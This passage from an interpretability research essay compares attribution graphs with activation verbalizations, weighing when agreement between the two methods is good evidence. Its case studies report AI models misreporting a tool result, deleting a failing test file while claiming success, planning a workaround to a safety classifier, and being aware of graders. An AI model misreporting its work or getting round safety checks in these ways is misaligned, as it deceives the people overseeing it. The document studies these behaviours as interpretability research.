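The choice of wrong graph strongly affects the corrected score. For the Austrian prompt, a good choice is the graph for "The river that runs through the capital of France is the". That graph would also support claims about European geography and the need for a river's name, so only more specific claims could raise the corrected score. If the wrong graph came from a piece of computer code and the judge accepted only 10% of the claims, the corrected score would rise to 0.78 even though the verbalization and the right graph were unchanged. EleutherAI, a research group, made the same point about testing feature descriptions.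 Counterexamples picked at random hardly test whether a description is precise, so the group also used counterexamples from similar features.

Patel and colleagues' results show how much a baseline can change the comparison between two tests. They first gave a language model a supernode's description and ten features, one of which belonged to the supernode. The model picked the right feature 93% of the time for their most inclusive groupings and 22% for random groupings. They then gave it ten texts, five of which activated features in the supernode, and it scored 83% for the inclusive groupings and 55% for the random ones. After correction for the baseline, the scores are 0.92 and 0.63, a wider gap than between the raw 93% and 83%. Both tests may also have been fairly easy, because the wrong options came from features that belonged to no supernode and the program had instructions to avoid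 groups for uninformative patterns such as punctuation.

A corrected score is also reliable only with many claims. With ten claims, a match rate of 80% for the right graph and 60% for the wrong one is a difference of two claims, which could easily be luck. If the wrong graph matches nine of the ten, one extra match for the right graph moves the corrected score from 0 to 1. Pooling the claims from many prompts and applying the correction once is therefore safer. The analyst should use the same claims with both graphs and count silence the same way for each.

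A low score can also come from poor labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that scoring SAE features through written descriptions makes it hard to separate the quality of the description from that of the feature. Similarly, a graph may contain the right features for Vienna, but with labels so poor that the judge finds no match.

### Programs that describe graphs

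Labelling one graph by hand can take an hour or two, which is too slow for a comparison that needs dozens of graphs. Patel and colleagues' program labels a heavily pruned graph for about 5 cents and a denser one for about 60 cents. However, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure of arithmetic graphs, so a verbalization that mentioned an intermediate digit would have had no matching label.

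ADAG (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) produces labels that fit the four claim types better. For each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it uses gradients to estimate which words in the prompt activate the neuron and which possible next words the neuron makes more or less likely. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. The output description is a claim about use, and an analyst can compare the input description with what a verbalization presents as encoded. Claude Opus 4.6 then merges the two descriptions into one summary, so an analyst who wants to keep the claim types apart should use the separate descriptions.

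To score a description, a second language model uses it to predict the neurons' effects, and ADAG calculates the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. Arora and colleagues scored a language model's descriptions and an expert's descriptions of eight groups in a graph of the Dallas prompt. The language model's descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for the expert's, but the language model was allowed to keep the best of 20 attempts.

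They also tested the groups by intervention. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered Llama's probability for "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised its probability for "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which is roughly what one would expect from the label.

The results were more mixed for a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, which fits the label. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, the opposite of what its label suggests. Switching off "urgent medication reminders" also lowered it to 0%, and Arora and colleagues think this group handles following instructions in general. A verbalization that mentioned medication safety would closely match the label "medication safety deflection", but the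 match would give a false idea of what that group does.

Probe prompting relies less on a language model's judgement. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test each feature in a graph on a handful of short extra prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and record where it is most active. Fixed rules then give it a role and a name. For example, the rules named one feature "say capital" because, on the extra prompts, it was consistently active just before "capital", including on "the" and "as". In the graph's original prompt about Dallas, it was most active on "is", which alone would have suggested a feature for that word.

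Birardi and Paulo tested the names by swapping one US state for another inside Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed the supernodes for one state, its capital and a city in it, boosted those for another state, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers. Similar swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs in questions about books' authors, but only 18.9% in questions about painters.

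These figures are for the best of seven combinations of supernodes, with a search for the right strength when the first attempt failed. The random features had the same advantages, so the contrast with them still holds. But a swap can succeed by boosting the features that promote the answer, which would confirm that the model uses "say Austin" without showing that it uses Texas as an intermediate step. Suppression alone is even weaker evidence, because in three of the four kinds of question, random features pushed down the original answer more than the named ones did.

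Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) present Circuit Oracle, a team of language-model agents that follow a graph's arrows to answer questions directly, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" They tested it on detecting spurious features, finding a secret that a model had been trained to keep, and getting past a model's safeguards. On all three tasks, it did about as well as or better than specialized methods that don't use the graph. Its answers are the easiest to compare with a verbalization, but they are a step further from the graph. To compare the claims properly, an analyst still needs to know which nodes and arrows an answer depends on.

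### Language models on both sides

All these programs use language models. Probe prompting assigns names by rules, but a language model first picks the concepts that matter in the prompt and writes extra prompts to match. If it leaves out "this is a test", no extra prompt will target that concept. Verbalizations also include a language model's guesses, so agreement between a graph and a verbalization is weaker evidence, because two models may have made the same plausible guess.

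The same verbalizer can produce both the graph's labels and the account of the activation. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability tools, found that an NLA's verbalizer can label SAE features without further training, and that its labels sometimes resemble those from other methods. If an analyst labeled the graph this way and then compared it with the same verbalizer's account of the activation, any agreement would partly reflect the use of one verbalizer for both.

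Language models may also know what a graph is supposed to contain. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that, on well-known circuits, agents may recall the published role of a component instead of working it out. This is a clear risk with the Dallas prompt, because papers have described its path through Texas many times, so new prompts are safer for a comparison.

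Using different models for different jobs also helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had a Qwen model and a Mistral model each describe SAE features, and tested each model's descriptions with the other. A comparison with a Claude NLA could use models from other companies to label the graph and judge the matches, though these models would still share much of Claude's general knowledge, including that Vienna is on the Danube.

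## Two published cases read with both methods

Anthropic's researchers have used both attribution graphs and verbalizations to study at least three model behaviours: a false report of a tool's result, the rhyme about the rabbit, and a tendency to calculate one answer and write another. They used different models for the two methods only when studying the rhyme.

### A false report of a tool's result

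Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran automated tests and found transcripts in which the model misreported a tool's output. In one, a user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model gave the result as 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its system prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also told it to report results accurately.

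Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred from NLA texts at several positions that the model had worked out 491 in advance and, when answering, attended back to this cached answer instead of the tool result. They then examined an attribution graph linking SAE features by gradient estimates. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. The model attended to both the early answer and the tool's output when it answered, but more strongly to the early answer.

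| Claim | Type | Story from the NLA texts | Graph | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer 491 is present before the tool runs | Encoded | Asserts | Asserts, as "ends in 91" | Agree |
| This early answer makes 491 more likely in the reply | Used | Asserts | Asserts | Agree |
| The model attends to the early answer instead of the tool result | Route | Asserts | Denies: it attends to both | Conflict |
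| The model associates its reply of 491 with deception | Encoded | Asserts | Silent | No comparison |

The first agreement is partly trivial. The tool returned 492, so anyone could work out from the transcript that 491 must have come from the model's own arithmetic. The two methods add evidence about when the model did the sum. Both place the result in the question, before the tool ran, rather than after the tool's answer, when the model could have done the sum as a check.

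Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the graph as support for their explanation and don't discuss the conflict in the third row. There is no conflict if "instead of" only describes which number the model reported. But if we take the phrase literally, the two accounts predict different behaviour. If the model ignored the tool, its reply wouldn't depend on what the tool returned. If two answers competed, the model might report the tool's answer on a harder sum, where the early answer would probably be weaker.

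A verbalizer can't detect such a competition because its input doesn't include the model's attention. By the time the model answers, attention heads have added information from the question and the tool's output into one list of numbers. Suppose the question contributes 3 units in an "ends in 91" direction and the tool's output contributes 2 units in an "ends in 92" direction. The list contains both, but these two directions don't record where each contribution came from. The "ends in 91" part could be identical if the model had recalculated the sum instead. An accurate verbalization could still mention both candidates, and perhaps which was stronger.

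Reading more positions shows when 491 becomes readable, but not whether the model later copied it or computed it again. So either the researchers inferred the route or the verbalizer guessed it. The verbalizer may well have guessed, because its warm start trains it on Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. However, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* found that NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B partly resist irrelevant statements and prevailing sentiments in those guesses.

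### Deception at the answer

The NLA texts also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave the false report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model was registering the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive.

Part of this argument follows from how transformers work. The model computes its activation at "491" only after it has chosen that token and read it back in, so that activation can't have caused the choice. The other part, that earlier tokens showed no sign of deception, is weaker because verbalizations in the blackmail test failed to mention a suspicion right next to the words where the model had written it down.

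Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports that SAE features for deception and deliberate errors were active on tokens after the false report. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, the simulated user asked things like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" These questions are consistent with the model treating its report as doubtful, but a fair test would also count how often simulated users question an honest report.

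The verbalizations fit the "noticing" interpretation only loosely. One, from the token after "491", describes the assistant as attempting to give a subtly wrong answer, but 491 is the right answer to the sum, and only the report of the tool's output is false. Another describes the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response, which concerns what it will do next rather than what it has already done.

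The graph can't show what happened after the answer, because it traces influences on the choice of 491, and later positions can't affect that choice. Explaining why the model didn't mention the discrepancy would require separate graphs for the rest of the reply.

### Who looked first

The two published accounts use the methods in different orders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with the NLA texts, then use the graph to validate them. They suggest using verbalizations to find hypotheses with little effort, then testing those hypotheses with methods that take more effort. In the system card, published three months earlier, the investigation starts with SAE features related to bugs and deception, which made the researchers suspect an intent to deceive. They then computed the graph, which pointed to a more innocent explanation, that two answers were competing. They used the verbalizer last,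 to support the claim that the model associated its answer with deception.

Both accounts could be accurate if the researchers returned to the transcript with a newer NLA. The earlier system card calls its tool an "activation oracle", but the tool wrote 256 tokens of free text and didn't answer questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview renames it an "activation verbalizer" for this reason. A reader who takes the old name literally will think that an investigator asked the model about deception.

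In both accounts, the second analyst knew the first reading, and neither account defines beforehand what would count as failure. A graph in which "ends in 91" features first appeared after the tool call would have contradicted the claim that the model had its answer before the call. A graph with no such features would have been easier to explain away, because the dictionary might lack them. The graph did change the researchers' minds, which is the best evidence that it was a real test, but the view it changed came from SAE features. The system card describes no point at which the graph could have refuted a verbalization.

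### The rhyme planned in advance

The two readings of the carrot couplet show at most that Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhyme as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and even this depends on how one interprets the verbalization.

Anthropic's interpretation has grown stronger over time. The Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, contains an earlier verbalization of the same line break, which describes a children's verse with a humorous twist and names a rabbit as the obvious character to have grabbed the carrot. Anthropic concluded only that the model viewed the text as a children's rhyme about a rabbit. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that their NLA texts "suggest" a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the texts "show" Claude planning.

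Saying that the model plans a rhyme is a stronger claim than the February conclusion, because it means the model uses the content its activations encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an extra reason to make this claim, since they could change the rhyme by editing the text. The verbalization alone supports little more than the February wording, because the word "carrot" can lead any language model to represent "rabbit", whether or not it is planning a rhyme.

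"Habit" would be better evidence than "rabbit", because carrots don't suggest it. It appears in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku and in the May verbalization, though not in the abridged one from February. But the verbalizer may have started from "rabbit" and generated "habit" as a rhyme, rather than decoding it from the activations.

Lindsey and colleagues had stronger evidence for planning, because their graph links the candidate words to both the rhyme and the final word. They also computed a graph for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features fed into features for comparisons such as "like a", so the model seemed to be steering the sentence towards its last word, and nothing in the verbalization corresponds to this step.

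The graph's result also went against its authors' expectations, so they are less likely to have seen a plan because they were looking for one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already knew this result when they set out to replicate it on the same couplet, and they knew from the earlier paper to look at the line break. Verbalizations that mentioned no rhyming word there would presumably have counted as a failure, but the test was lenient because the word was so easy to guess.

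Another problem is that Opus 4.6 may have memorized the couplet. Lindsey and colleagues published it, with its ending, in March 2025, and Opus 4.6's training data includes public web text up to May 2025. The second line that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give for Opus 4.6 is identical to the one Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, although the two models have the same developer and may simply tend to produce the same line. If Opus 4.6 did memorize the couplet, "rabbit" at the line break would partly reflect the published example, and the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the same model, could have memorized it too. Using a new couplet would avoid this.

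The graph evidence is selective too. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their CLT may have lacked features for those words, or that the model may not always plan. A poem without such features therefore couldn't count against either the method or the claim. They also say that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

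The missing comparison looks feasible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan, and used it for an intervention on this couplet. The NLA's text at the line break could be compared with the 2025 graph, which would give two readings of the same model at the same position.

### Answer thrashing

A case in the Opus 4.6 system card comes closer to that standard. During training, the model sometimes calculated one answer and kept writing another, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In the published transcript, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 but gives it as 48. It writes that it keeps typing 48 by accident, and finally submits 48.

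The researchers knew of a likely cause, which was that the training data listed the wrong answer, 48, for this problem, so the model had received higher reward for giving it. They computed an attribution graph for the "48" in the transcript and traced it back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement. They also verbalized the activation at a token in the problem statement, and the resulting text described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

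Both readings place 48 in the problem statement, before any working. This agreement is more informative than their agreeing on "rabbit", because the correct answer is 24 and a reader who solved the problem wouldn't arrive at 48. The graph could also have contradicted the hypothesis. If 48 had come from an arithmetic slip, such as doubling 24, the arrows should have led back to the working.

Neither reading shows that the model had memorized the answer. A "say 48" feature could also reflect a quick wrong guess. The verbalization suggests that the model recognized the problem, but Anthropic had fine-tuned the verbalizer from an early snapshot of the same model. If that snapshot had already learned the wrong answer, the verbalizer could have recognized the problem and supplied 48 itself. Memorization is the best explanation because of the faulty training label, which neither method found. The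 analysts weren't blind here either, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the memorization hypothesis came before the NLA work.

Two months later, Anthropic revised its general explanation. Claude Mythos Preview also thrashed during training, in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than Opus 4.6. But it did so on things like variable names in code, where there was no wrong answer label. Anthropic now attributes thrashing more broadly to memorized sequences. The original account of the triangle problem may still be right, but the agreement of two methods on one transcript was little evidence of the cause in others.

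### Verbalizations beside single features

In other transcripts, the researchers compared verbalizations with individual SAE features rather than a full attribution graph. This comparison can test whether the activations encode what a verbalization describes, but not whether the model uses that information or through which steps it affects the output.

The best of these matches comes from the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room" and mentions vodka only later. At the word "next", a feature for Russia became active, and the verbalizer described the text as opening with Russian. That description is literally false because the text is in English, but it also points to Russia, which the first six words barely hint at. The verbalizer came from an early snapshot of the model and might share its odd tendency to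 infer that English prompts come from Russian speakers. The SAE feature makes that explanation for the match less likely, because its activation depends on the vector and not on a language model's guess. However, the researchers already knew that the reply was in Russian, so they knew which feature to look for.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview shows why both methods should be applied at the same position in the transcript. A safety classifier had blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote out the plan, but verbalizations from the moment of the block described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by suggesting that the features track getting around a check and don't imply that the model thought it wrong. That may be right,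 but the readings come from different points in the transcript, and the model's view of its plan could have changed in between.

The clearest disagreement comes from a case in which the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Verbalizations at about 10% of tokens mentioned a grader, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests. SAE features indicated rule-breaking, but none indicated awareness of a grader.

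Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizations because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant feature. However, the system prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. The verbalizer could have picked this up from the activations and elaborated on it at one token after another. The researchers did not test whether thoughts of a grader affected the model's behavior.

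## How much agreement should raise confidence

When a graph and a verbalization both point to "rabbit" or to 48, the agreement looks like strong evidence because two very different methods gave the same answer. Philosophers of science call this reasoning triangulation, or an argument from robustness. It depends on a condition about how the methods go wrong, and if that condition fails, agreement can be weaker evidence than the better method's result alone.

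### The argument for triangulation

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compares two ways of supporting a conclusion. A chain of reasoning fails if any step fails, so ten steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed only 60% of the time. Alternative routes to the same conclusion all fail only if every one of them does. If each of m methods fails with probability p₀, and the failures are independent, then:

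```
P(all m methods fail)  =  p₀^m
```

If two methods each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. With three such methods, all fail 0.8% of the time. Agreement on a wrong answer can be rarer still, because the methods must also pick the same one. If each failing method picked at random from the same ten wrong words, two methods would both fail and match only 0.4% of the time. Real mistakes are less random than this, and in a poem about a carrot, two failing methods could easily both pick "rabbit".

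The formula gives the chance that the methods fail together. The chance that a claim they agree on is false also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

Wimsatt also warns of "illusions of robustness", in which methods only seem independent. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups as well as individuals. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models, built by biologists with differing views, predicted that group selection would rarely matter. When the biologist M. J. Wade tested it on flour beetles, it had a strong effect. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions among the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt attributes this pattern to shared habits of simplification. A shared wish to dismiss group selection can't explain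 it, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to the idea.

### Independence given the truth

Two good methods should often agree simply because both respond to the truth. The condition therefore can't be that their results are unrelated. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give a condition that guarantees a gain from combining two methods that each support a claim. Once we fix whether the claim is true, one method's result must carry no information about the other's. If G means that the graph supports the claim and V means that the verbalization does:

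```
P(G and V | true)   =  P(G | true)  × P(V | true)
P(G and V | false)  =  P(G | false) × P(V | false)
```

The strength of a result as evidence for a claim is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratios for the attribution graph and the verbalization multiply if the two results are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false.

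Two methods can use different equipment and theories and still fail the condition. In an invented murder case from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood. Of the others, 40% have blond hair and 40% have type A blood. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower it to 33%. The dependence comes from how the traits are distributed among the suspects, even though the hair and blood tests have nothing important in common.

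Stegenga and Menon don't suggest that such cases are common. Philosophers have paid more attention to methods that share a doubtful assumption. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA could transform one type of bacteria into another, including results from chemical analysis, enzymes and ultraviolet absorption. All six tests used the same purified substance. Critics objected that the substance could contain up to 5% protein that the chemical tests wouldn't detect, and that this protein might be the real cause of the transformation. The conclusion was right, but one impurity could have distorted the results of all six tests. A shared assumption does little harm if it is well established, as wave optics is for microscopes.

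Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, doubts that scientists can easily tell whether their methods are independent. They often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so some of the later agreement is built in. A verbalizer would have this problem if its developers had adjusted it until it reproduced known results from attribution graphs. Stegenga also argues that evidence from several methods usually conflicts, and that robustness then gives no guidance on what to believe. Hey (2015) replies in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, defending robustness as an aim of inquiry even when evidence conflicts. When a single graph and verbalization match, the doubt about independence matters more than the problem of conflicting evidence.

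### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst is checking claims about what a model's activations encode, and 30% of them are true. The graph supports 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, while the verbalization supports 70% and 35%.

To update on a result, the analyst multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, then converts back to a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds:

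```
prior odds               0.30 / 0.70  =  0.43

                         ratio                  new odds    probability
graph alone              0.80 / 0.20  =  4        1.71         63%
verbalization alone      0.70 / 0.35  =  2        0.86         46%
both, if independent     4 × 2        =  8        3.43         77%
```

With independent errors, agreement raises the probability from the graph's 63% to 77%.

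Now suppose that in 15% of cases, whether the claim is true or false, a cue in the prompt makes both methods support it. Each method's overall rates stay the same, and in the other 85% of cases the errors are still independent. The cue then accounts for 15 percentage points of each rate. When the claim is true, the graph's rate without the cue is (0.80 − 0.15) / 0.85 and the verbalization's is (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.85. Multiplying these two rates by each other and by 0.85, the share of cases without the cue, gives the agreement that arises without it:

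```
both support, claim true    0.15 + (0.65 × 0.55) / 0.85  =  0.571
both support, claim false   0.15 + (0.05 × 0.20) / 0.85  =  0.162

ratio         0.571 / 0.162  =  3.5
new odds      0.43 × 3.5     =  1.51
probability                     60%
```

Agreement now gives 60%, which is less than the graph alone. The cases in which only the graph supports the claim are what remains of its overall rates:

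```
graph only, claim true      0.80 − 0.571  =  0.229
graph only, claim false     0.20 − 0.162  =  0.038

ratio         0.229 / 0.038  =  6
new odds      0.43 × 6       =  2.57
probability                     72%
```

The analyst should therefore be more confident when the verbalization doesn't support the claim than when it does.

Of 1,000 claims, 300 are true. With independent errors, the methods agree on 168 true claims and 49 false ones. With the cue, they agree on 171 true claims and 113 false ones, so nearly all the added agreement is on false claims. Among the claims the graph supports when the cue is present, the verbalization also supports 71% of the true ones and 81% of the false ones. The verbalization's support therefore counts slightly against a claim that the graph already supports.

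### What produces the reversal

The result depends most on keeping the overall rates fixed. With those rates, the graph supports 20% of false claims, and the cue accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points. Without the cue, the graph supports 76% of true claims and only 6% of false ones, a ratio of 13. If the verbalization doesn't support the claim, the cue must have been absent, because the cue always makes both methods support it. The missing support is still mild evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 0.30 / 0.65, or 0.46. Multiplying 13 by 0.46 gives the 6 above.

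If the cue instead caused errors on top of the original rates, the graph would support 83% of true claims and 32% of false ones. Confidence in a claim would then be 53% with the graph's support alone and 56% with agreement, so agreement would help a little and there would be no reversal.

The cue also has to be common enough. With the overall rates fixed, the graph alone always gives 63%, and the other results change as follows:

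| Share of cases with the cue | Both methods support the claim | Only the graph supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77% | 44% |
| 5% | 71% | 50% |
| 10% | 66% | 58% |
| 15% | 60% | 72% |

The reversal begins at about 12%. Both columns cross 63% at the same point, because the graph's 63% is an average over the cases where the verbalization supports the claim and those where it doesn't.

The example also assumes that the cue is equally common with true and false claims. If it occurred in 15% of true cases but 5% of false ones, confidence after agreement would be 72%. The reversal would also be weaker if the cue affected the verbalizer only some of the time, because a verbalization that didn't support the claim would no longer prove that the cue was absent.

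An analyst who doesn't know about the cue will report 77% when the right figure is 60%. An analyst who can see which prompts contain the cue can do much better by using a separate figure for each kind of prompt. Agreement leaves the probability at its starting value of 30% on prompts with the cue and raises it to 94% on prompts without it. In this example, checking whether the prompt suggests the claim is more useful than running the second method.

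### Using one method twice

An analyst could also sample several verbalizations and look for claims that recur. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) shows that repeating one method can raise confidence more than adding a second. In its model, an instrument is either fully reliable or gives random answers. In one example, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one positive report from each of two independent instruments raises it to 77%. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive reports, so getting two suggests that the instrument is reliable.

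If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report, two instruments checking the same prediction are better than one when

```
2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r)  <  1
```

A verbalizer can repeat a systematic error, so its mistakes aren't random in this way. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) instead treats an unreliable source as systematically biased towards one answer. Under this assumption, two sources whose reliability is fully independent always do better than one source used twice. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier) confirms this result in a more detailed model.

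Claveau and Grenier's model also shows that a second positive report from the same source can lower confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%, and the source reporting on it is 75% likely to be reliable. The hypothesis makes two predictions, each of which has a 33% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A positive report on one prediction raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%, but a positive report from the same source on the other lowers it to 67%. Both predictions are unlikely to come true even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports are evidence that the source is biased towards positive answers. The probability of bias rises from 8% to 39% after one report and to 67% after both. They conclude that variety of evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

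A verbalizer might mention a grader, a hidden test and a fear of punishment in the same transcript. Although any one of these mentions might support the claim that the model suspects a test, all three together might suggest that the verbalizer produces such themes too readily, especially if it also produces them for ordinary conversations.

Neither model fits a verbalizer exactly. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both treat an unreliable instrument as giving no relevant information, but a verbalizer often gets the theme right and the details wrong. Its reliability therefore depends on the kind of claim.

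### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong test of whether methods are usefully different. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from one plant's pollen moving in water. He found the same motion with pollen from other plants, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first plant's grains as the cause. Particles of powdered minerals moved too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were nearly identical and could have shared many faults, yet together they helped show that the motion comes from the liquid.

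On this account, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that the method will find the result and a remaining rival predicts that it won't. In the worked example, the verbalization can't rule out the cue as a rival explanation, because both methods support the claim whenever the cue is present. It also can't rule out the association between carrots and rabbits, which could put "rabbit" in both readings without any plan.

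A small change to a prompt can rule out a rival explanation that an entirely different method doesn't. An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which could have caused the switch, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also found faulty training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. A verbalizer's mistakes can't explain what the training data contains. However, the data doesn't establish that the model believed its user was Russian, because training on such pairs could have taught it to switch languages without that belief.

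Several checks can also agree and all fail to rule out the same alternative explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizations more often mention being tested when the transcript is a test than when it is real use, and that making the prompts more realistic reduced these mentions. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test also changed the verbalizations as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the results would look the same if the activations tracked only how artificial a prompt looked. The three checks support the claim that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but not the claim that it is a belief about being tested.

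### Causes of shared error

The most obvious shared cause is the wording of the prompt, which can suggest an answer to the model, to a verbalizer that confabulates from the prompt's themes, and to whoever labels the features. For example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas" suggests Texas to all three. A "rabbit" feature may really be active because of the word "carrot", but it is a mistake to count that feature and a matching verbalization as two pieces of evidence for a plan.

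Attribution graphs and verbalizations are both based on the same activations. If "Texas" correctly appears in both outputs, that supports the claim that the activations encode Texas but adds little support for the claim that the model uses it.

Methods that read activations can also miss the same things. Judges learned little from NLA texts about whether a hint had caused a model's answer, and Denamganaï found the same for an activation oracle and the logit lens. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which tokens it favours. In the worked example, a claim that neither method supports has a 5% chance of being true if their errors are independent. The chance rises to 9% if 10% of cases are invisible to both methods and the overall rates are unchanged.

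Training on similar text could also lead both methods to make the same errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on activations from text like that used in pretraining. If a graph's features were learned from similar text, both methods may describe an unusual prompt as something more familiar.

Language models bring shared assumptions to labelling features, writing the summaries for a verbalizer's warm start and judging whether claims match. Suppose a feature responds to formal test-like layouts, and a labelling model calls it "awareness of being tested". If the verbalizer makes the same association, a judge will correctly report that the label and the verbalization match, although both are wrong about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the usual test of a label can't detect this mistake, because a label for something merely correlated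 with the feature's role can still predict when the feature is active.

A single analyst who uses both methods can make their readings agree even when neither tool is at fault. After reading a verbalization that mentions deception, the analyst may label ambiguous features to match it, look harder for deception features, or choose the token position where those features are most active.

Selective reporting does the same to a whole set of results. Even if their errors are independent, the two methods in the worked example agree on 7% of false claims. Someone who checks 20 false claims has about a three in four chance of finding at least one such agreement, which could look convincing if published alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their case studies to introduce readers to the method, and they show curated excerpts from the verbalizations. Cases chosen this way can show that the methods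 sometimes agree, but not how often they agree on something false.

### Real differences between the methods

The methods still differ despite these shared causes. A verbalizer may add Texas from its own knowledge, but that can't make a "Texas" feature active in the graph.

The methods also tend to fail in different ways. A CLT may lack a feature or skip an intermediate step, which usually leaves something out of the graph, while a verbalizer often adds something false. Without a shared cue, both should rarely support the same false claim, because the graph would usually have to contain a bad label or features that don't match what the model does, and the verbalizer would have to invent or misread the same thing.

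Many of the errors that the two methods share arise when someone puts the numbers into words, so agreement should raise confidence more when a label doesn't rest on a language model's guess. Researchers can test the label "ends in 91" by running many sums and checking when the feature is active. There is no comparable test for a label such as "suspicion" or "planning", and a language model can easily supply either word from context.

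### Strong and weak agreements

Agreement deserves the most weight when it concerns specific content that a well-informed reader of the prompt wouldn't guess. A model's own mistakes are especially useful, because a language model relying on general knowledge would tend to give the right answer. Agreement on facts that the transcript settles deserves almost no weight. Denamganaï proves that a description of an activation can't contain more information about such facts than the transcript itself does.

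| What the two readings agree on | Weight | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt concerns Austria | Almost none | Anyone can read this in the prompt |
| "Texas" is present in the Dallas prompt | Weak | The question suggests it, and it is a familiar published example |
| "Rabbit" is present at the end of the carrot line | Weak as evidence of a plan | The carrot suggests a rabbit even without a plan |
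| The model calculated 491 before the tool ran | Moderate for the timing, weak for the number | Arithmetic gives the number, but not when the model worked it out |
| Russia is present by the sixth word of the "Mom is sleeping" prompt | Fairly strong | Those words barely suggest it, though the researchers knew the reply was in Russian |
| The wrong answer 48 is present in the problem statement | Fairly strong | Solving the problem gives 24, though the researchers already suspected memorization |
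| The model took a particular route to its answer | Little more than the graph alone | The verbalizer's input doesn't show the route |
| The model had no suspicion of being tested | Weak | Both methods can miss the same thing |

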